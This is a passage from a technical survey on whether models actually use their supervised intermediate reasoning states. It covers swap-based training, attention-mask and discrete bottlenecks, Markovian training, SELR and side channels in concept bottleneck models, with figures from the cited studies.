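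Among latent reasoning methods, *INTACT* (2026) comes close to training on effects. It keeps the language model frozen and trains an encoder to replace written steps with blocks of latent vectors, so that the model's predictions for the rest of the solution match those it makes after the written steps. In the pens problem, the block that replaces "4+5=9" must lead the model to continue with "3×9=27". However, the method does not swap blocks between questions, so the loss can't separate the block's effect on the predictions from the question's.

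*LIFT* (2025) intervenes on written reasoning instead. It replaces a step with a false statement, measures how much less likely the original answer becomes, and fine-tunes the model to increase this effect. This is a weaker target than the swap loss because any drop in the probability of 27 counts, even if 30 becomes no more likely.

Without such training, a swap may not have the predicted effect. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model. In one example, the model had an intermediate value of 2 and then had to add 3. Inserting the state from a question with an intermediate value of 12 should have produced 15. None of the 384 swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer, though 13 changed the answer in other ways. Each swap replaced the state of only one token, so the model may have kept the value elsewhere.

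### Programs, pairs and computing time

The biggest obstacle for language tasks is the need for a program that gives the right answer for combinations of step values that no question contains. A swap loss needs those answers, whereas a step loss needs only the correct value of each step. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) also notes that the researcher has to supply this structure.

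The equations in GSM8K solutions could supply the answer expected after a swap. In the problem about John's grass, the second step gives 4 months between cuts. If a swap changes this to 6, the remaining equations give 12/6=2 cuts a year and an answer of 200 dollars instead of 300. But a trainer has to know that the 4 in 12/4=3 is the number of months, not the 4 inches in the question. Some swaps also make little sense. For example, with a value of 5, John would cut his grass 2.4 times a year.

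Graph problems such as ProsQA have a clear program, but many swaps have no defined result. If the donor's first step leads to a category that doesn't appear in the original question, no search from there can reach an answer. For any task with several valid solutions, the trainer also has to choose which one to turn into a program.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of questions, so the expanded GSM8K set gives about 148 billion ordered pairs for a single variable. Many are uninformative because the donor doesn't change the target. For example, a donor with 9 pens per box leaves it at 27. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues sampled 50,000 original questions with 20 donors each, and tried to ensure that half the donors would change the answer. Each pair requires running the model on both the donor and the original.

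Choosing pairs carefully may matter less than having many of them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) searched frozen models for the subspace that holds a variable. Its method needs no executable program or curated pairs, yet it did about as well as a standard method that has both, given the same amount of data and training. However, the method locates a variable that a model already uses and does not provide the correct answers for training a model to use a new one.

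Training can also be slow and unreliable. Geiger and colleagues found that results depended heavily on which part of the network they assigned to each variable, and that late layers didn't work in the digit task. Most InterpBench models took one to eight hours to train on a single GPU. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, includes a strictly trained transformer with only six layers and 64 coordinates per state. Training it took 70 hours on a faster GPU, after a search for suitable loss weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied strict training to 30 more programs, and only 8 of the resulting models passed its checks.

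## Architectures that force the answer through the supervised states

Training on swaps penalises a model for using a bypass but leaves the bypass in place. A designer can remove it with a *bottleneck*, a restriction that makes all information used for the answer pass through the designated states. If the restriction is part of the architecture, no choice of weights can get around it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which pairs of questions the trainer sampled.

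The last step in the pens question needs both the number of boxes and the 9, so we assume the designated states hold both. The table compares three bottlenecks, from loosest to strictest.

| Design | What enters the answer's computation | What is cut | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | every layer at the designated positions | the question and all other positions | other layers at the designated positions; extra content in the states |
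| Separate module | only the designated vectors | other layers as well | extra content in the vectors |
| Separate module with discrete codes | only the values 3 and 9 | extra content as well | how each module computes its output |

### Attention masks

An attention mask adds a number $M_{ij}$ to the score $s_{ij}$ that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+M_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+M_{ik}}}$$

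The number is 0 for an allowed pair and $-\infty$ for a forbidden pair, whose attention weight is then exactly zero. Language models already use such a mask to keep positions from attending to later ones. A bottleneck forbids more pairs, so the answer position can't attend to the "three", the "4" or the "5".

Blocking only those words isn't enough, because later positions such as the question mark may already hold results computed from them. The mask has to cover every position that has had access to the numbers, apart from the designated ones. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) handles the same problem for questions about images. Its mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the image, and does the same for the question's tokens, which could otherwise pass visual information on. The image can then reach the answer only through latent tokens, which have no labels. The answer tokens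 can still attend to the question.

A mask between positions is the same at every layer, so the answer position can still copy a 27 from an earlier layer at the designated position. A designer can prevent this by keeping only the designated vector and feeding it into a fresh run of the model or into a separate module.

Some masks only weaken a connection. In *Sep-Latent* (2026), the model writes out its steps with separator tokens among them. Training gradually reduces attention to the steps so that their content moves into the separators' hidden states. But a small attention weight can still let information through, because later layers can amplify a weak signal.

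Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, combined a mask with labelled latents. They had a model break 96,000 questions about images into two to four steps, each with the coordinates of an image region and a description of it. During training, small decoders had to recover the coordinates and description from the latent for that step. In the last phase, a mask gradually cut the answer tokens off from the image and the question.

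This design leaves two routes around the supervised states. The number of latents is fixed, and those beyond the labelled steps have no target, so they can carry anything that helps with the answer. The model also returns to full attention at test time, so the answer can draw on the image directly. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* likewise removes its mask, then trains the model further with both routes open. A temporary mask can train a model to put useful information into its latents, but the finished model can still answer without using them.

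Attention weights are a poor way to find out whether a model uses its latents. Viveiros and colleagues measured them in LanteRn, one of the models that bypassed its latents. The answer tokens gave 0.24% of their attention to the model's own latents and 0.34% to correct ones. When the researchers replaced the latents with zeros, which contain no information, the share rose to 1.43%. The latents in *MUX* (2026) receive more attention than CODI's in 85% of examples, but this is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses them.

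### How much a state can carry

A choice among $n$ equally likely values carries $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about 6.6 bits for 100 values. A vector of 2,048 coordinates, stored in 16 bits each, can hold 32,768 bits, or nearly 5,000 times as much.

A mask that sends everything through such a vector therefore excludes very little. If the numbers of boxes, red pens and blue pens each range from 0 to 99, together they need about 20 bits and fit into two coordinates. The state can give a readout of 9 and still contain the 3, the 4 and the 5. Later layers can use those three numbers to count by colour, bypassing the 9 even though everything they receive passes through the state.

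32,768 bits is an upper limit, because rounding and normalisation destroy small differences and the network has to learn a code that its later layers can read. But models can still fit a lot of information into one vector. In *Hybrid Token Compression for Vision-Language Models* (2025), a mask makes the text tokens get all their information about an image from one continuous vector instead of 580.

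Adding noise lowers the ceiling. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a coordinate whose signal has variance $P$ and whose noise has variance 1 carries at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+P)\ \text{bits}$$

With $P = 9$, this is about 1.7 bits per coordinate. Four coordinates could then carry about 6.6 bits, roughly enough to specify one of 100 values, but 2,048 coordinates could carry about 3,400 bits. Limiting the whole vector to 6.6 bits would take noise about 15 times as large as the signal in every coordinate. Noise is therefore much more practical when the state is small.

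A mask can also give the model a reason to store extra information. If the designer hides the question and labels only the 9, the model can't answer unless the state also contains the number of boxes or the total. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the condition under which a set of labels is complete:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

Here $X$ is the input, $C$ the labelled values and $Y$ the answer. Given the labelled values, the rest of the input should add almost no information about the answer. In the earlier example with either three or four boxes of 9 pens, the label leaves out one bit, and the answer loss rewards the model for carrying that bit through the state.

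### Markovian training

Text is a much narrower channel than a sequence of hidden states, and people can read it. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer from their written reasoning alone. The model reads a question $q$ and writes its reasoning $r$. The same model then has to predict the answer $a$ from $r$, without access to $q$. The reward is

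$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid r) - \ln \pi'(a \mid r')$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the original model, and $r'$ is the reasoning that copy writes. The reward is positive if the new reasoning and the trained model together make the correct answer more likely than the original model did. A further penalty keeps the reasoning close to text that the original model might write.

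For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version that could still see the question when it answered. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| Other school mathematics (SVAMP) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
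| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Hiding the question lowered the average score by 3.6 points, and most of that drop came from MMLU. The drop on GSM8K may be partly due to the training method, because a version that also hid the question but used a simpler gradient scored 62.2%.

This design hides the question from the model when it produces the answer, but not while it writes the reasoning, so the 27 in "3×9=27" need not come from the 9 on the line before. The model could work out 27 as it reads the question and then write steps that lead to it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's computation.

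The limit on the length of the reasoning doesn't rule this out either. For GSM8K the limit was 100 tokens. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 17 bits, and 100 tokens can carry about 1,700. An early version of the paper, *Markovian Agents for Truthful Language Modeling* (2024), points out that the model could simply give the answer as its reasoning unless the text to be predicted is much longer than the reasoning.

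The later version relies on limited computation instead. If a problem is too hard to solve while reading the question, the model needs the extra passes that writing provides. On the addition task, the untrained model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total, while the trained one wrote partial sums such as 6 + 89 = 95 and 95 + 38 = 133. The argument is reasonable for sums of 15 numbers, but much weaker for an easy question like the one about the pens.

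Viteri and colleagues also damaged the reasoning in several ways and compared how much accuracy each version lost. The version that couldn't see the question lost 25.0 points more on ARC-Challenge and 5.3 more on GSM8K, but 1.5 fewer on addition. Replacing digits is the closest of these tests to editing an intermediate value, and there the two versions' losses differed by only half a point on average. On GSM8K, the version that could see the question lost slightly more under this test. Deleting or garbling text caused most of the extra loss.

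The trained Llama model's reasoning also helped other models predict GSM8K answers, including GPT-2. This is good evidence against a private code, which GPT-2 would be unlikely to decode. But the reasoning would also help other models if Llama had worked out the answer beforehand and put it at the end.

Viteri and colleagues contrast their method with work by Lyu and colleagues, who had a model translate the question into code for a separate program to run. If the model writes `3*(4+5)`, the computer must calculate 9 and use it to get 27. But the model could also write code that just prints 27.

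### Self-explainable latent reasoning

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, restrict the explanation instead of the answer. Their method, SELR, trains one model both to reason in latents and to translate those latents into text. Let $x$ be the question (with its image, if there is one), $Z$ the latents, $S$ the written steps and $a$ the answer. The two losses are

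$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid x, Z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{explain}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\log p(S \mid Z)$$

where $|a|$ and $|S|$ are lengths in tokens. To write the explanation, the model receives the latents and a prompt, but neither the question nor the image. Zhao and colleagues describe the latents as a self-contained information bottleneck, which is true for the explanation.

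The answer doesn't have to go through the latents $Z$, because the first loss depends on both $x$ and $Z$, which leaves every bypass from the input open. A model can count the pens by colour, answer 27 from the question, and store "4+5=9, 3×9=27" in its latents for the explanation. *LaME* (2026) similarly calls its fixed number of supervised "reason tokens" an information bottleneck, but its final output can still attend to the original input.

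A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 42.5% on GSM8K using SELR with six latents and 64.1% using written steps. In a simpler version, the explanation loss raised accuracy from 34.0% to 35.0%. On six benchmarks with images, it raised the average for a Qwen model from 61.5% to 63.7%. As with other step losses, these gains may come through the shared weights, especially since the same model writes the explanations.

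To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 1 how well each decoded explanation agreed with the model's answer. The version with the highest overall score averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They interpret the gap as evidence that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning.

The lower agreement on wrong answers may instead be evidence that the model computes the explanation and the answer separately. If it computed its answers from the decoded steps, a wrong answer should usually come with steps that lead to it, and agreement should be high for both right and wrong answers. But garbled explanations on hard questions could also lower agreement, so the rating doesn't settle whether the model uses the steps to compute its answers.

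SELR would become a real bottleneck with a small change, if the model answered the way it explains, from the latents and a prompt without the question. The answer also could not draw on the first run's other layers, because only the fed-back vectors would pass into the second run. Extra content in those vectors would still be a problem, since six vectors of 2,048 coordinates can hold up to 196,608 bits.

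### Discrete codes and separate modules

A designer can remove the extra content by replacing each vector with a standard code for the value it represents. The readout picks the highest-scoring value, and the next module receives only that value's code. If 9 scores highest in two states, with a lead of 5.27 in one and 5.36 in the other, the next module receives the same code for both. It also receives no information from directions the readout ignores.

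Picking the top value gives no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice unchanged. One solution is the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax. Without the noise, the two states above assign weights of 0.743 and 0.749 to 9 at $\tau = 3$, so the weights still carry some information about the lead. At $\tau = 0.01$, both weights are 1 to within a computer's precision. Training can therefore start at a high temperature, where the gradients are useful, and gradually lower it to remove this extra information.

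Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, lowered the temperature between these two values while training networks to run graph algorithms. One example is breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node. At each step, every node and every edge has one of a small set of states, and a single module computes the next ones:

$$X^{t+1},\, E^{t+1} = \mathrm{Processor}(X^t,\, E^t,\, A,\, S^t)$$

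Here $X$ and $E$ are the states of the nodes and edges, $A$ is the graph and $S$ contains numbers such as edge lengths. The labels give the correct states after every step, and the network trains on each step from the correct previous states. Each node can receive a message from only one neighbour at a time.

The numbers in $S$ could let information bypass the supervised states, because they are not restricted to a small set. But the module uses them only to help determine which neighbour's message a node receives, and the network can change them only in fixed ways, such as adding 1 or moving a number along an edge. The graph also stays visible, because each step of the algorithm needs it.

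Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks with discrete states, trained on graphs with at most 16 nodes, made no errors when running any of six algorithms on graphs with up to 1,600 nodes. On breadth-first search with 1,600 nodes, one ordinary network got 98.5% of nodes right but never got every node in a graph right. Without the discrete states, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's design did no better than the ordinary networks.

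The small number of states also allows a much stronger check than testing on sampled questions. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states. A node's next state depends on its own state, one neighbour's state and the edge between them, which gives at most eight cases. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked the possible transitions and the rule for choosing a neighbour in their trained networks, so they could guarantee correct results for a graph of any size. Their check shows that every step follows from the previous states, which an interchange intervention can show only for the pairs a researcher tries.

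*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach. It trains a neural controller, extracts a discrete model from it by a fixed rule, and verifies that this model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. The proof applies to the extracted model, and extending it to the network requires further assumptions, such as a limit on leakage.

The guarantees depend on having labels for a complete algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train networks to perform breadth-first search without step labels, and no setting gave perfect validation accuracy. The best networks used their $k$ node states mainly to record distance from the start, and stopped following the algorithm beyond distance $k$. A discrete bottleneck alone was not enough to produce the intended steps. The bottleneck also wasn't especially narrow, since one bit per node adds up to 1,600 bits per step on the largest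 graphs.

The restrictions also limit what a network can compute. With one message per node, for example, it can't average over all of a node's neighbours in a single step. The networks also didn't determine when to stop, because they were run for the same number of steps as the real algorithm.

### Side channels in concept bottleneck models

In a strict concept bottleneck model, the final classifier receives only yes-or-no concepts. To recover accuracy, designers can add a *side channel*, a set of unlabelled units that the classifier also receives. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a side channel on the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts, and on animal photographs with 9 of 85. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

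| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts only | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| With a side channel of 20 units | 64.4 | 91.9 |
| With a side channel and training on corrected concepts | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8 | 92.5 |

The side channel recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but it could also make the concepts irrelevant. With 500 side units and no training on corrected concepts, correcting the concepts hardly changed accuracy on the birds, but with 20 units it still helped. Capacity alone doesn't explain the difference, because naming one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits, so 20 yes-or-no units could already have encoded the species.

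The extra training adapts Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term for corrected concepts. With this term, the model responded to corrections about equally well with 20 and 500 side units, and correcting every concept raised its accuracy on the birds above 90%. A model with a large bypass can therefore still use its supervised values, provided training rewards it for doing so.

A correction can also leave the side channel out of date. In the model by Kalampalikis and colleagues, changing a concept has no effect on the side channel, which may still contain information that fits the old value. Marcou and colleagues deal with this by learning how the concepts and side units vary together. For one concept score $c$ and one side unit's score $r$, a correction of size $\Delta c$ changes the expected side score by

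$$\Delta r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}\,\Delta c$$

If the concept's score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the side unit's score, raising the concept's score by 4 raises the side unit's by 2. The side unit's score changes only to the extent that the model has learned a covariance between the two.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly measured how much models rely on side channels by replacing the side channel's contents with values that don't depend on the input and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even in a task where the concepts were sufficient and the final classifier could have used them. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrected concepts while its side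 channel still carries a lot of information about the answer.

Some models need a side channel to help compute the answer, even though their concepts contain all the necessary information. For example, a linear classifier can't compute the XOR of two concepts. If the side channel supplies "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", the classifier only has to add them. A language model could have a similar problem if its designated state contains everything needed but too few layers remain to finish the calculation.

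Designers can also penalise the use of a side channel. Debot and Marra added a loss term for differences between a model's predictions with and without the channel. On photographs of celebrities, one model's accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, while most of the weight in its final layer moved to the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues switched the whole side channel off at random during training, so users can leave it off afterwards to get predictions based only on concepts.

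### The computation on either side

Suppose a designer uses the strictest bottleneck for the pens question. The first module reads the question and outputs the codes 3 and 9, and the second receives only those codes and outputs 27. The answer has to depend on the 9, but the bottleneck doesn't determine how either module computes its output.

The first module could count by colour, get 12 + 15 = 27, and divide by 3 to produce the 9. The second module would then multiply the 9 by 3 to get back to 27. Swapping the 9 for another number would always have the predicted effect, even though the model had worked out the answer before it produced the 9.

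The concept model by Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, may do something similar. They worried that a final classifier could tell dogs from cats by small differences in the probabilities of "head" and "tail", which both animals have. They replaced it with a fixed table of each class's concepts, and scored each class by adding up the probabilities of its concepts. Two classes with the same concepts always get the same score. But the class labels also train the concept layer, and the concept labels for each image include only concepts listed for its correct class. The layer could therefore learn to recognise a cat first and then switch on the concepts listed for cats. Sun and colleagues say that their labelling to some extent fuses concept prediction with class prediction.

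The second module could compute something unintended from the correct values. If every training question has three or four boxes, it might memorise a table of products and fail on a question about seven. If they all have three, it might triple the other value regardless of the number of boxes.

Small codes make this kind of error easy to find. With 100 possible sums and ten possible numbers of boxes, the second module has 1,000 possible inputs, and a researcher can test them all. The first module is much harder to check because it reads ordinary text. The designer could split it into one part that extracts the 3, the 4 and the 5 and another that adds the 4 and the 5. If each number is below 100, the adder has 10,000 possible inputs, which a researcher can also test in full. Each further split makes more of the computation checkable, but it requires another labelled step with a limited set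 of values, and many language tasks don't divide into such steps.
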